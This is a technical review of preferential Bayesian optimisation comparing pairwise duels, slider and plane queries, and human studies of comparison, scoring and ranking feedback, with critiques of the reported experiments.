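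The knowledge gradient did slightly worse than the rule of Astudillo and colleagues in one reported test, on the two-dimensional Levy function with error-free answers. It finished 0.0191 from the best value, against 0.0182 for their rule. Its model assumed noisy answers, so it avoided close pairs that would have given clear answers. The gap is tiny, but it shows that a more exact rule can do worse when its model of the person is wrong.

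### Local searches in up to 102 dimensions

The tests by Astudillo and colleagues and by Wu and Gardner used at most 7 dimensions. As dimensions increase, a program that considers the whole space has too many unexplored regions to choose from. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the search to the area around a good option. Its most robust method, TuRPBO, keeps a box around the current favourite and draws challengers from inside it. The program doubles the sides of the box if challengers keep winning and halves them if they keep losing. When the box becomes very small, the program starts again elsewhere.

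A second method, PrefSQP, compares the current option with d nearby points. It uses the results to estimate the slope and curvature of the utility, then moves in the predicted best direction. Both methods use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the true distribution of utilities with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, proved that the true distribution is skewed and concluded that this approximation is usually very poor. Menn and colleagues found the approximation good enough for curvature estimates to help in practice.

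The tests used functions of 6 to 96 dimensions, with about 10 duels per dimension and 10 runs. Local search did best on steep, complicated functions with many dimensions. On smooth functions, searching the whole space was competitive and sometimes better, because local search could get stuck near a bad starting point.

They also tuned the controllers of two simulated walking robots, Hopper (d = 33 parameters) and Walker2D (d = 102). Each run started from the best of 5d random controllers, and the search then tried 10d more (330 for Hopper and 1,020 for Walker2D). The table shows the average reward of the best controller found.

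| Search | Hopper, 33 dimensions | Walker2D, 102 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread random points | 360 | 113 |
| Rule of Astudillo and colleagues | 629 | 122 |
| PrefSQP | 427 | 202 |
| TuRPBO | 768 | 275 |

The Walker2D result is more convincing than the Hopper result. On Hopper, the standard deviation of rewards between runs was about 300, so ten runs are too few to be confident that TuRPBO beats the rule of Astudillo and colleagues. The local searches also tried far fewer bad controllers, which would matter with a real robot that can fall over.

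However, they depend on a reasonable starting point. When the search began from two random controllers, methods that follow the slope found worse controllers than random search, and TuRPBO did no better than random search on Hopper.

These results weaken the claim by Mikkola and colleagues that duel searches are difficult to scale beyond two dimensions. The claim was fair for the pair model, but a program that models utility and searches locally can make progress in 102 dimensions with about a thousand comparisons. A person who took 4 seconds per comparison could finish in about 70 minutes, not counting time spent watching the robots. Real answers might be less useful than the simulated ones because, as Menn and colleagues point out, people can be inconsistent and cannot always tell two options apart.

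The computation for a duel could take longer than answering it. Walker2D runs with TuRPBO averaged 4.7 hours on eight processor cores, or about 17 seconds per duel. The computation a Gaussian process needs rises steeply with the number of answers, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* describes such searches as poorly suited to fine-tuning language models for this reason.

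## Simulated searches with projective queries

In a duel, the simulated person picks the better of two options, whereas with a slider they find the best point on a whole line. The simulation computes that point from a known test function and reports only its position, so the search program still never sees the function's values. Mikkola and colleagues built a search method that uses these answers and compared it with duels on functions of up to 20 dimensions.

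### A slider question in symbols

A projective query consists of a direction ξ and a reference point x, and the answer is α*, the value of α at which u(αξ + x) is highest. At least one coordinate of ξ must be zero, and x gives the fixed values of the settings where ξ is zero. For the brightness slider with contrast at 12, ξ is (1, 0) and x is (0, 12). Moving the slider to α = 16 shows version 16 × (1, 0) + (0, 12) = (16, 12). If the photograph looks best there, α* is 16. The next query could vary contrast at that brightness, using ξ = (0, 1) and x = (16, 0).

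With two settings, this definition allows only horizontal and vertical lines. A third setting, such as saturation, makes slanted lines possible. For example, the direction (1, 0, 0.5) raises saturation by half a step for every step of brightness and leaves contrast unchanged.

### From a position to a likelihood

The program puts its Gaussian process on utility, which avoids the doubled dimension of the pair model. It then needs a likelihood, a formula for how probable an answer would be under each possible surface. Mikkola and colleagues start from Thurstone's model, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ at every position. Another position β would then beat the chosen position α with probability

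q(β) = Φ((u(β) − u(α)) / (√2 σ)).

They treat the comparisons with m other positions as independent, although all of them share the noise at α. The chance that α wins every one is then

(1 − q(β₁)) × (1 − q(β₂)) × … × (1 − q(βₘ)).

This product fails on a continuous line because each extra comparison multiplies it by a number below 1, so it shrinks towards zero however good the chosen position is. Suppose σ is 1, the best position is 16, and utility falls by a quarter of the squared distance from it. If the person chooses 16, the product over the other 32 positions is 0.17. On a slider with ten times as many positions over the same range, it would be about 3 in 100 billion.

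The solution is a product integral, which weights each comparison by its share of the line. With m equal shares, each factor becomes 1 − q/m, and as m grows the product approaches

exp(−∫ q(β) dβ).

The program scales the line to length 1, so the integral is the average of q, the chance that a random position on the line would beat the chosen one. The log-likelihood of an answer is minus that average, so it lies between −1 and 0. It also equals the chosen position's soft-Copeland score along the line, minus 1.

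### Infinitely many comparisons with the weight of one

The answer stands for infinitely many comparisons, but their weights add up to 1. In the example, choosing position 16 has a likelihood of 0.94 under the true surface. Under a surface of the same shape that peaks at position 0, half the line would beat position 16, but the likelihood is still 0.61. The slider answer is therefore only 1.55 times as likely under the true surface as under the other one. A single duel in which 16 beat 0 would practically rule out the other surface, because position 0 is better by 64 units on that surface.

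No slider answer can favour one surface over another by more than a factor of e (about 2.72). If the formula is rescaled slightly to make it a proper probability distribution over positions, the information gain is at most 0.06 bit per answer, far below the 5.0-bit ceiling for 33 positions. Under the formula, a person behaves very erratically, stopping at the best position at most 2.7 times as often as at the worst. The claim that a slider answer is equivalent to infinite comparisons therefore holds only for the orderings it implies, because the program gives those orderings far less weight than infinitely many separate answers would have.

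The search can still work because the limit affects the program's uncertainty more than its best estimate. The estimated surface is flat before the first question, so even weak evidence puts a peak near the chosen position. The low weight also reduces the harm from a careless drag of the mouse. But the program needs many answers before any of its estimates have low uncertainty, and it may keep exploring after a person's answers have made the best region fairly clear.

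The program computes the integral by sampling positions (the team's "pseudo-observations") from the line and averaging q over them. As the search goes on, it draws more of them from near the chosen position, so close rivals have more influence on the average. The program then finds the most probable surface and applies the Laplace approximation around it. In the usual model of duels, the distribution over surfaces has only one peak. The slider likelihood does not guarantee this, so the program could return a surface that is not the most probable one.

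Every sampled position also adds a point to the Gaussian process. With 25 samples per answer, for example, 100 answers would produce 2,600 points. The longest experiment, on a 20-dimensional function, took 24 hours on 24 processors.

### Choosing the next line

The program's main rule is a version of expected improvement. It scores a line by

E[max(0, highest utility on the line − μ*)],

where μ* is the highest estimated utility anywhere so far. It estimates this by drawing random surfaces from the model. Suppose μ* is 1.0 and three surfaces reach 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 at their highest points on the line. The improvements are 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so the line scores 0.23. The formula assumes that the person will find the highest point without error.

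Preferential coordinate descent takes less computation. Its queries vary one setting at a time, in a fixed order, while the others stay at their best estimated values. Unlike ordinary coordinate descent, which discards earlier answers, it keeps them in the Gaussian process. Mikkola and colleagues also tested random lines, lines through the current best point, and lines whose highest utility was most uncertain.

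### One hundred questions on four functions

Each slider run began with one question per setting, while the other settings had random values. Every method was limited to 100 questions, and the computer added a small Gaussian error to the function's values. The team averaged 25 runs for each slider strategy and 100 for each of the two duel strategies.

All five slider strategies beat both duel strategies on every function, even when the program picked the lines at random. Coordinate descent did best on three functions and expected improvement on the fourth.

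| Function | Settings | Dimensions in the duel model | Best strategy | Does one setting's best value depend on the others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hump camel | 2 | 4 | Coordinate descent | Partly |
| Hartmann | 6 | 12 | Coordinate descent | Yes |
| Levy | 10 | 20 | Coordinate descent | No |
| Ackley | 20 | 40 | Expected improvement | No |

The last column, which follows from the functions' formulas, suggests that the tests were unusually favorable to sliders. The Levy function is a sum of ten parts, each involving one setting. The Ackley function combines the settings, but the best value of each is zero whatever the others are. Error-free answers to the opening questions would therefore contain every coordinate of the best point before the program had chosen any line. The program isn't given this information, but one round of error-free coordinate descent that kept each answer would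 reach the optimum.

The six-hump camel function is nearly as easy. If the first coordinate starts at 1, an error-free search along the second coordinate and then the first reaches a value of −1.010. A third search comes within 0.001 of the minimum, −1.032. The settings interact strongly only on the Hartmann function, so the sliders' advantage there is the most convincing of the four.

Coordinate descent's loss on the Ackley function is also odd, because this function doesn't require questions about directions between the coordinates. Mikkola and colleagues attribute the loss to the method's inability to use such questions, but errors in the answers are a likelier cause. Far from the minimum, moving one of the 20 settings across its usual range changes the function by only about 0.2, while the function ranges up to about 22. Even a small error could make the wrong position look best. The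 program also recalculates its best point after every answer, so it may move settings that were already right.

### An almost perfect answerer

The experiment counted a search along a whole line as one question, the same as a duel. If the line has a single peak, finding the best of 33 positions takes six error-free comparisons, so 100 slider answers could replace about 600 duels. A person would have to do some of that work by dragging the slider back and forth.

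The simulated person also made almost no mistakes. The theorems on winner feedback showed that choosing the best of many options saves the most questions when there are no errors, and saves little when the options are nearly tied, as neighbouring positions on a slider usually are. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) adds a just-noticeable difference to the model, a threshold below which a person cannot tell which option is better.

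Suppose a person notices only differences of more than 1 unit. With the utility curve used above, positions 14 to 18 then look equally good. If the person stops at one of these five at random, the average loss is 0.5 unit, too small to notice. But if the program searches over 20 separate settings, each with the same curve, and treats each answer as exact, the losses add up to about 10 units. The person would easily notice that the result was worse than the best option, even though every slider looked right.

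A person may also have no idea where to put the slider. Mikkola and colleagues suggest that a future program could accept "I do not know" as an answer and avoid questions the person cannot answer. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine methods, including sliders and duels, and finds none that models this kind of answer and only one that models indifference.

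The duel program was also handicapped by its use of the pair model of González and colleagues, which, according to *High-Dimensional Dueling Optimization with Preference Embedding*, is suitable only for spaces of pairs with up to about six dimensions. Three of the four tests exceeded that. Mikkola and colleagues conclude that a slider program is preferable whenever people can answer slider questions, though they add that duels may be more convenient when there are few settings. Their results support choosing the slider program over that duel program, but they don't show how much of the gap came from the type of question.

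### When settings interact

Asking about one setting at a time can fail when a change to one setting only helps if another changes too. Suppose a brighter photograph needs more contrast, and utility is

u(b, c) = −(b − c)² − 0.01 × (b + c − 32)²,

where b is brightness and c is contrast. The best version is (16, 16), and a narrow ridge of good versions runs diagonally towards it. At (6, 6) the utility is −4. Raising brightness to 7 lowers it to −4.61, and so does raising contrast to 7. Lowering either setting is worse still. Both sliders therefore tell the program to stay at (6, 6), although raising both settings by one step would improve the utility to −3.24.

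With a continuous slider, the search would move slowly along the ridge instead of stopping. After each answer, the adjusted setting would be only about 2% closer to 16 than the other setting, so halving the distance would take 35 error-free answers. Real answers would hardly be precise enough for such small moves. A single slider that raised brightness and contrast together would lead straight to (16, 16).

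Mikkola and colleagues cite a convergence guarantee for coordinate descent, but it requires a smooth function without misleading local peaks, among other conditions. Even when the guarantee holds, the search could take far more questions than a person would answer. The guarantee doesn't apply at all on the photograph's grid. The Gaussian process may help, because answers from several lines can reveal a ridge that no single line shows. The program could then move its best estimate along the ridge without asking about a slanted line.

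### Sliders and pairs with the same model

Koyama, Sato and colleagues (2017) provide a cleaner comparison in *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds*, which describes the earlier slider system that Mikkola and colleagues cite. They modelled utility in every condition and varied the type of question. People adjusted one slider, chose between two images or chose the best of four.

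Koyama and colleagues' slider can change every setting at once. The first slider joins two random points, and each later one runs from the current best point to the point with the highest expected improvement. The program can extend the slider a little at both ends because people may feel uncomfortable choosing an end. Mikkola and colleagues think lines involving many settings are harder for people, but Koyama and colleagues argue that users don't have to understand the settings, only watch the image and stop where it looks best. Their argument seems right for a photograph, but less so for an object whose parts have to be judged separately.

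The program records each answer as a Plackett-Luce choice among only three options, in which the chosen point beats the two ends of the slider. Adding more points from the line did not significantly improve the results, probably because the Gaussian process already assumes that utility changes smoothly between the ends.

These two comparisons can affect a program's estimates more than the infinite number in the other model. With the noise setting that Koyama and colleagues used in simulations, a surface that put the chosen point 0.1 below one end would give the answer a likelihood of less than 0.00005. The lowest possible likelihood in Mikkola and colleagues' model is 0.37. The number of comparisons a program derives from an answer is therefore a poor indicator of how strongly the answer affects its estimates.

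The simulations used a bell-shaped function in 2, 6 and 20 dimensions, with 20 runs per condition. Searches using sliders generally got closer to the best point, and faster, than searches using choices between two or four options. This is better evidence for sliders than the test against the pair model, because the advantage appeared even when all the programs modelled utility.

The function probably exaggerated the advantage, since its peak was at the exact centre of the space. Early in a search, the program has the least information about the edges and tends to pick points there. Suppose it picks (0, 0) and (1, 0.6) in a square whose best point is (0.5, 0.5). In a duel, the better option is 0.51 from the best point. A slider between the two passes through (0.59, 0.35), which is 0.17 away. Koyama and colleagues point out that a slider crosses the space even when one end is at the edge, while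 choices among separate options can waste several questions there.

They also chose their duels with a weak rule. Following Brochu's method, they paired the current best point with the point of highest expected improvement, and this method came eighth of nine in Fauvel and Chalk's later benchmark. A better rule might have narrowed the gap.

### Crowds adjusting a photograph

Koyama and colleagues also tested the system with paid crowd workers, who adjusted six settings of a photograph: brightness, contrast, saturation and the balance of red, green and blue. For each slider, the program took the median of at least five workers' positions. Each worker answered twice, with the slider reversed the second time, and the program discarded answers from workers whose two positions differed by more than a quarter of the slider's length.

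The spread of the workers' slider positions showed how reliable an answer was. If the positions had a standard deviation of 0.1 slider lengths, the program multiplied its noise setting by 1.6. At 0.3 the multiplier was 90, so the answer had almost no influence. A single choice between two photographs doesn't show how reliable the answer is, though disagreement among several workers would.

The search used 15 sliders per photograph, which cost $5.25. Other crowd workers then compared the results with the originals and with automatic corrections by two Adobe programs. On six photographs, the crowd's version won between 23 and 32 of the 33 votes. The search therefore found versions many people liked, but the comparison doesn't show whether sliders were necessary, because none of the competing versions came from pairwise choices.

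A second experiment did compare the types of question. Workers tried to match a reference photograph using sliders, pairs or sets of four, and the team measured the remaining colour difference. Sliders came closer to the target over 20 rounds. But each condition had only three runs, and matching a visible target is easier to judge than taste because it has a right answer.

A slider task took longer than a choice, but less than twice as long, including the time for reading instructions and answering twice. Koyama and colleagues estimated that the slider search needed fewer than half as many questions to converge, so it probably also saved time. If the same time ratio held for the four test functions of Mikkola and colleagues, the duel programs would get fewer than 200 questions, instead of 100, for the same answering time. This correction is much smaller than the one based on counting error-free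 comparisons, which would give them 600 duels.

### Searching a plane

A question can also cover two dimensions. In *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020), the person uses a grid of images to look for the best point on a plane. Clicking an image makes it the centre of a new grid that covers a quarter of the area, and the fourth click gives the answer.

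For the example photograph, a single plane would contain all 1,089 versions. The first 5 × 5 grid could show brightness and contrast at 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32. The next three grids would have steps of 4, 2 and 1, so the person could reach any version in four clicks. They might still miss the best one if it lay in a small region of good versions between the images in the first grid.

With more settings, the program has to choose which plane to show. It places the current best point at the centre and the point with the highest expected improvement at a corner. It then picks the second direction to maximize the average expected improvement over 25 points on the plane. The plane contains the line that the earlier system's slider would have shown, so an error-free answer can never be worse than the slider's. The program records that the chosen point beats the centre and the four corners. The team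 left out other points to save computation.

Koyama and colleagues compared plane searches with slider searches on a bell-shaped function in 5 and 15 dimensions and the Rosenbrock function in 10 and 20. The Rosenbrock function has a long curved valley, so its settings interact much more than those of the Levy or Ackley function. With 50 runs per condition, plane searches were significantly better at every stage on all four problems.

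Even random planes beat sliders the program chose. Choosing the plane carefully began to help after 1 to 10 questions, depending on the problem. So for simulated users who answer without error, adding a dimension to the question helped more than choosing a better line. A plane search also involves four choices among 25 images, so counting questions understates the difference in human effort.

Six people tried the plane search on photographs with 12 settings. Each worked on two photographs for 15 plane searches and pressed a button when satisfied. They pressed it in 11 of the 12 tasks, after an average of 5.4 searches. In the other task, the participant said the original photograph had already been satisfactory. At 14.8 seconds per search, 5.4 searches take about 80 seconds, enough time for 20 comparisons at 4 seconds each. The study didn't test sliders or pairwise comparisons, so it can't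 show which method would have been fastest.

One participant reported choosing designs "based on criteria that I didn't have at the beginning". The images had apparently changed what this person wanted, but the program assumes a fixed objective and weights early and late answers equally. Koyama and colleagues suggest letting users discard old answers. The only self-described expert in the group wanted to adjust the settings directly as well.

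The team expects that letting each question cover three or more dimensions would further reduce the number of questions. They stopped at two because people can view a plane on a screen at a glance but would have to explore a space with more dimensions by trial and error. The grid may not work for sounds, because people cannot compare them by listening to several at once.

### More settings and fewer questions

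Researchers have tested slider searches less than duels in spaces with very many settings. Mikkola and colleagues and both of Koyama's teams stopped at 20 dimensions, and Koyama and colleagues warn that Bayesian optimisation tends to perform poorly beyond that. They suggest that a user with more settings should first choose the relevant ones. A virtual character's face, for example, can have about 50 settings, and sometimes around 1,000. The local duel searches of Menn and colleagues reached 102 dimensions, but on different tasks, so we can't tell from these results which type of question works better in such large spaces.

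A newer slider method by Satoshi Koide and Ayano Okoso (2024) alternates between refining good options and exploring the whole space. It uses the expected utility of the better option, the same quantity Astudillo and colleagues used to choose duels. Menn and colleagues left the method out of their tests because it had no public implementation, and they doubt that slider answers are possible in every application. With a robot's walk, for example, a person cannot drag a slider and see the result at once if each position requires a new trial.

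Menn and colleagues also group Mikkola and colleagues' method with those that assume preferences depend on only a few directions. This seems too harsh. Each question covers one line, but the Gaussian process covers all the settings, and the program can choose a different line every time. The method needs the utility to be smooth enough for answers on one line to be informative about others, which is a weaker assumption.

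Other systems let the designer lead the search. In *BO as Assistant*, designers move as many sliders as they like while the program estimates their goal from those movements and offers suggestions they can ignore. Designers don't have to answer formal questions, so the number of questions is no longer a useful measure of their effort.

Designers still use pairs as well. In *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design*, Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues (2025) show designers two advertisements at a time and search for one that the designers like and that meets a target for predicted clicks. Koyama also co-authored that paper.

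## Experiments with people: accuracy, time and effort

In the simulations described so far, a formula produced every answer, with no effort and few mistakes. Much of the evidence on how people answer is about scoring, the most familiar alternative to pairwise comparison.

### Seven tasks, scored and compared

Shah and colleagues posted seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 workers, who earned 20 cents each and received one of two versions at random. In the scoring version, the worker gave a number for every question, such as the distance between two cities. In the comparing version, the worker saw the same questions in pairs and picked the one in each pair with the larger answer.

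To make the two versions comparable, the team turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Two of the tasks, rating product taglines and search results, had no right answers, so "error" for these means the share of answers on which workers disagreed.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
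|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

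On every task, people made fewer errors and took less time when comparing items than when scoring them. For distances between cities, the scores gave the wrong order 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two distances by first estimating each in miles and then checking which number is larger. Someone may be sure that Seattle is farther from Miami than Boston is from Chicago without knowing either distance. If they are right, the result doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality. Under that inequality, no calculation on a set of data can add information about the quantity behind it, so scores must contain at least as much information as any comparisons derived from them. But it doesn't limit comparisons that people make without scoring first. The gap also can't come from some workers scoring everything too high,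 because the team compared each worker's scores only with that worker's other scores.

The advantage in time is less clear than it appears in the table, because the times are for whole tasks. If each question appeared in only one pair, the people comparing gave half as many answers. On that assumption, comparing was much quicker per answer for spelling and distances, about equally quick for four other tasks, and took about one and a half times as long for taglines. The tagline task is also the most like learning a preference, and its errors differed by only two percentage points between the two methods.

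Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better estimate. Under the theorem by Shah and colleagues, comparisons give a better estimate only if their noise is low enough. They checked this on the three tasks with suitable data. They drew five workers at random from each group, used those workers' answers to estimate the true quantities on a scale from −1 to 1, and repeated this 100 times.

For distances, the average squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For spelling, where the two kinds of answer were almost equally noisy, scores had a slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358. For piano notes, comparisons had the lower error, 0.44 against 0.51, but the results varied by about 0.3 from draw to draw. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better on all three tasks.

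### Agreement between raters

Many newer studies measure how well raters agree, since matters of taste have no correct answers to check against. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected expert judgments of aesthetic quality both as comparisons and as scores on a five-point scale. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. The experts used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases while another did so in 81%.

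Comparisons also had irregularities. Some experts never declared a tie, while others declared one in up to a quarter of cases, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. Every expert also chose option A more often than not, which would suggest position bias if the order was random.

Part of the benefit of pairwise comparison may come from seeing two options together, whatever the person is then asked to do. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or ranked two translations without marking errors. Agreement was highest when they marked errors side by side. The paper suggests that annotators who only ranked may have been swayed by length. Raters who share such a bias can agree with each other and still be wrong, so high agreement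 is only indirect evidence of accuracy.

One study, *PRE* (2024), found the opposite pattern. Agreement was 0.46 for ratings and 0.30 for preferences, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This doesn't show that ratings are more reliable, because raters gave preferences only for pairs that had tied on the ratings, and people find close pairs the hardest to compare. It does suggest that agreement on preferences will be low late in a search, when most of the remaining pairs are close.

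Comparisons of long or specialised texts can also be noisy. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators preferred the output from the higher quality level in 66.9% of comparisons and agreed with the majority of other annotators in 66.2%. If every pair were equally hard, an answer that is right 66.9% of the time would provide about 0.08 bit of information. If some pairs were easier than others, the average would be somewhat higher.

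The evidence on speed is mixed. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people to judge how well captions fit images. Comparisons were faster on average and produced better agreement, but the sample is too small to measure a difference in speed with much confidence. The paper also cites a study of paintings by Bethi and colleagues, where using comparisons cut the average annotation time by 60%.

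People may also feel that a ranking built from comparisons reflects their taste better. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), participants rated the same items with stars, with comparisons and with numbers on a scale of their own choosing, then picked the ranking that described them best. They picked the ranking from comparisons most often, even though they tended to favour whichever method they had used last. Comparisons also took the most time in total, because the study asked about every possible pair. Numbers on a self-chosen scale took the longest per question, since people had to remember all their earlier ratings.

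### How long richer answers take

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) timed four kinds of answer on the same task. Twenty-one crowd workers looked for a magazine cover photograph with a given balance between realism and vivid colour. They compared pairs, ranked all the images shown, ranked only some of them, or used sliders to set a desired and a minimum level for each quality. The sliders differ from a projective query because the person sets limits instead of looking for the best point on a line. The workers then rated each method from 1 to 5.

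| Answer | Mean time | Standard deviation | Mental effort | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2.8 s | 1.4 s | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| Limits set with sliders | 9.7 s | 4.7 s | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Full ranking | 11.5 s | 12.3 s | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| Partial ranking | 16.7 s | 14.0 s | 3.00 | 3.58 |

A partial ranking contains less information than a full one but took longer, probably because people first had to decide which images to rank. A full ranking took four times as long as a comparison, but people rated it as less effort. A program that penalizes questions for the time they take would therefore not always choose the ones that people find less effort to answer.

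The largest of these experiments compared six kinds of answer in searches with live feedback. Ou and colleagues recruited 635 people and kept the 360 who passed checks on things like speed and consistency. Each person helped a program tune either summaries of news articles or the colours of photographs. They rated one option, chose between two, rated several, or ranked several in one of three ways: without ties, with ties, or with gaps showing how far apart the options were. After four opening rounds, people could stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

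People who rated one option at a time needed the most rounds. Lists took longer per round than pairs, but about the same time per option. In most of the team's tests, lists did not significantly reduce the number of rounds.

The results may have been better, though. For the summaries, average satisfaction out of 100 was 57 with single ratings, 64 with pairs and 74 with rankings that allowed ties. The difference between pairs and rankings with ties was significant in a direct test, but a broader model showed no significant differences among the five methods that presented more than one option. The team recommends rankings with gaps, partly because the program's learned utility was higher with them. That utility is the program's own estimate, so it is weak evidence that people got what they wanted.

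All six interfaces had an "I don't know" option. People who had to rank without ties used it more than those who could declare a tie, so some of their "I don't know" answers seem to have expressed indifference rather than uncertainty.

### Saying how much better

Wilde and colleagues tested scale feedback in simulation and with people. The simulation used a driving task with ten features and 284 simulated users. They measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when the two point the same way. The baseline was a pairwise comparison with an "about equal" option.

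When the program chose questions by information gain, alignment after 20 questions was 0.77 with comparisons and 0.86 with scale feedback. A table in the paper's appendix gives 0.79 and 0.90 for the same experiment. In that table, ten scale answers did about as well as 20 comparisons (0.81 against 0.79), so a scale answer was about as useful as two comparisons.

The simulated users positioned the slider more consistently than real ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 compared with the 0.35 that the team estimated for people. At a standard deviation of 0.3, scale feedback still achieved better alignment, but the two methods predicted new answers almost equally well.

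In the studies with people, a robot had to serve a drink. Participants watched pairs of videos online and paid attention to the choice of drink, the robot's speed, the height of its path and two details about a pan. They answered ten questions of each kind, then ten more that the team used only for testing. The program chose the questions in the table at random in the first study, which had 18 people, and by information gain in the second, which had 14.

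| Measure | Study 1, scale | Study 1, comparison | Study 2, scale | Study 2, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the test answers | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| Rating of the learned behaviour, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease of answering, out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Expressiveness, out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The log-likelihood measures how probable the test answers were under the learned model, and closer to zero is better. Scale feedback scored much better in both studies. But people found it harder, did not find it more expressive, and did not clearly prefer the behaviour it produced. The differences in their ratings of the behaviour were small and went in opposite directions.

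The test answers were also given on a scale, which favoured the model trained on scales. Predicting a slider position requires knowing how far that particular person tends to push the slider, and comparisons reveal little about that. If the scores use natural logarithms, a program that gave all 21 slider positions equal probability would score about −30. The models trained on comparisons scored much lower, so they were confidently wrong about slider positions, and the best model trained on scales scored only slightly higher.

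Wilde and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated the analysis of the first study with a test set of three scale answers and three comparisons per person. Scale feedback still did better, but half of that test set was scale answers, so the new test reduces the bias without removing it.

The team suggests the task was too easy for the behaviour to differ, since ten questions of either kind were enough to find a path people liked. Scale feedback could still help a program predict choices between mediocre paths. That would matter for training a robot on the whole reward function, but not for someone who only wants the drink served well.

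### Pairs that people cannot tell apart

Effort also depends on which question of a given kind the program asks. When Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain, participants said after each question whether they could tell the two robot movements apart.

Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not distinguish, while information gain mostly avoided them. The difference was significant on both simulated tasks. Participants spend time on such pairs and give answers close to random, so a badly chosen comparison can waste more effort than a slider. The team did not report answering times, so we don't know how many minutes information gain saved.

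In the first drink-serving study, choosing scale questions by information gain instead of at random also improved the log-likelihood, from −36.2 to −29.7.

### A molecule on copper

Mikkola and colleagues tested projective queries with people on a problem from materials science. The users had to find the most stable way for a camphor molecule to sit on a copper surface. Each of the 24 questions in a session asked for the best value of one of the six settings that describe the molecule's position and orientation. The four users were two experts (a doctoral student and an experienced researcher), a non-expert, and a bot that answered at random.

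The team then calculated the energy of each session's final placement, before and after a simulation moved the molecule to the nearest stable position. A lower energy means a more stable placement.

| User | Energy as placed, eV | Energy after shifting, eV | Steps to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | −0.454, −0.371 | −1.023, −1.029 | 62, 39 |
| Expert 2 | −0.611, −0.564 | −1.007, −1.030 | 37, 45 |
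| Non-expert | −0.481, −0.511 | −0.771, −0.762 | 32, 56 |
| Random bot | −0.365, −0.612, 2.231, −0.216 | −0.643, −0.753, −0.959, −0.783 | 70, 63, 127, 88 |

After the shift, all four expert sessions ended at lower energies than the other six. This is good evidence that slider answers to only 24 questions about six settings can convey an expert's knowledge. Before the shift, however, the experts and the non-expert both averaged −0.50 eV, and the bot had the lowest single value. Mikkola and colleagues explain that people put the molecule too high above the surface because height was hard to judge on the screen. The experts had turned the molecule the right way, and the simulation corrected the rest. On average, the non-expert's final energies were no better than the bot's.

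Both experts already knew the best solution, so the study tests whether a program can recover a known answer through sliders. That is easier than helping someone discover what they want. The experts might have done as well by placing the molecule by hand, but the study did not test this.

The study also had no pairwise condition, so its ten sessions cannot show that sliders need fewer questions or less time than comparisons. Even the gap between experts and others rests on three people, who each contributed two sessions. Mikkola and colleagues say that ten samples need further validation.

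### Information per minute

If a slider answer carries s bits and a comparison carries p bits, the slider saves time as long as

time per slider answer < (s/p) × time per comparison.

For s, we use the brightness slider with 33 positions, all equally likely to be the best. If, as before, utility falls by a quarter of the squared distance from the best position and slider answers follow the Plackett-Luce model, each answer carries about 2.6 bits. For the time per comparison, we use the 2.8 seconds that crowd workers needed for cover photographs.

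| Comparisons the program asks | Bits per comparison | Slider may take, in comparisons | Slider may take, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-chosen distant pairs, almost no errors | 1.0 | 2.6 | 7 |
| Pairs that differ by 2 units | 0.47 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Pairs that differ by 1 unit | 0.16 | 16 | 45 |

The limit ranges from 7 to 45 seconds, depending almost entirely on how good the comparisons are. The first row requires a program with a good enough estimate of the curve's shape to select pairs on either side of the likely peak. The last row describes a program that often presents close pairs.

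Koyama and colleagues found that a slider task took less than twice as long as a choice, which here would mean under 5.6 seconds. At that speed, the slider wins in every row. At 9.7 seconds, the time people needed to set limits with sliders, it loses to well-chosen pairs but beats the others. A projective query should take less than 9.7 seconds, because the person doesn't have to decide which limit to move.

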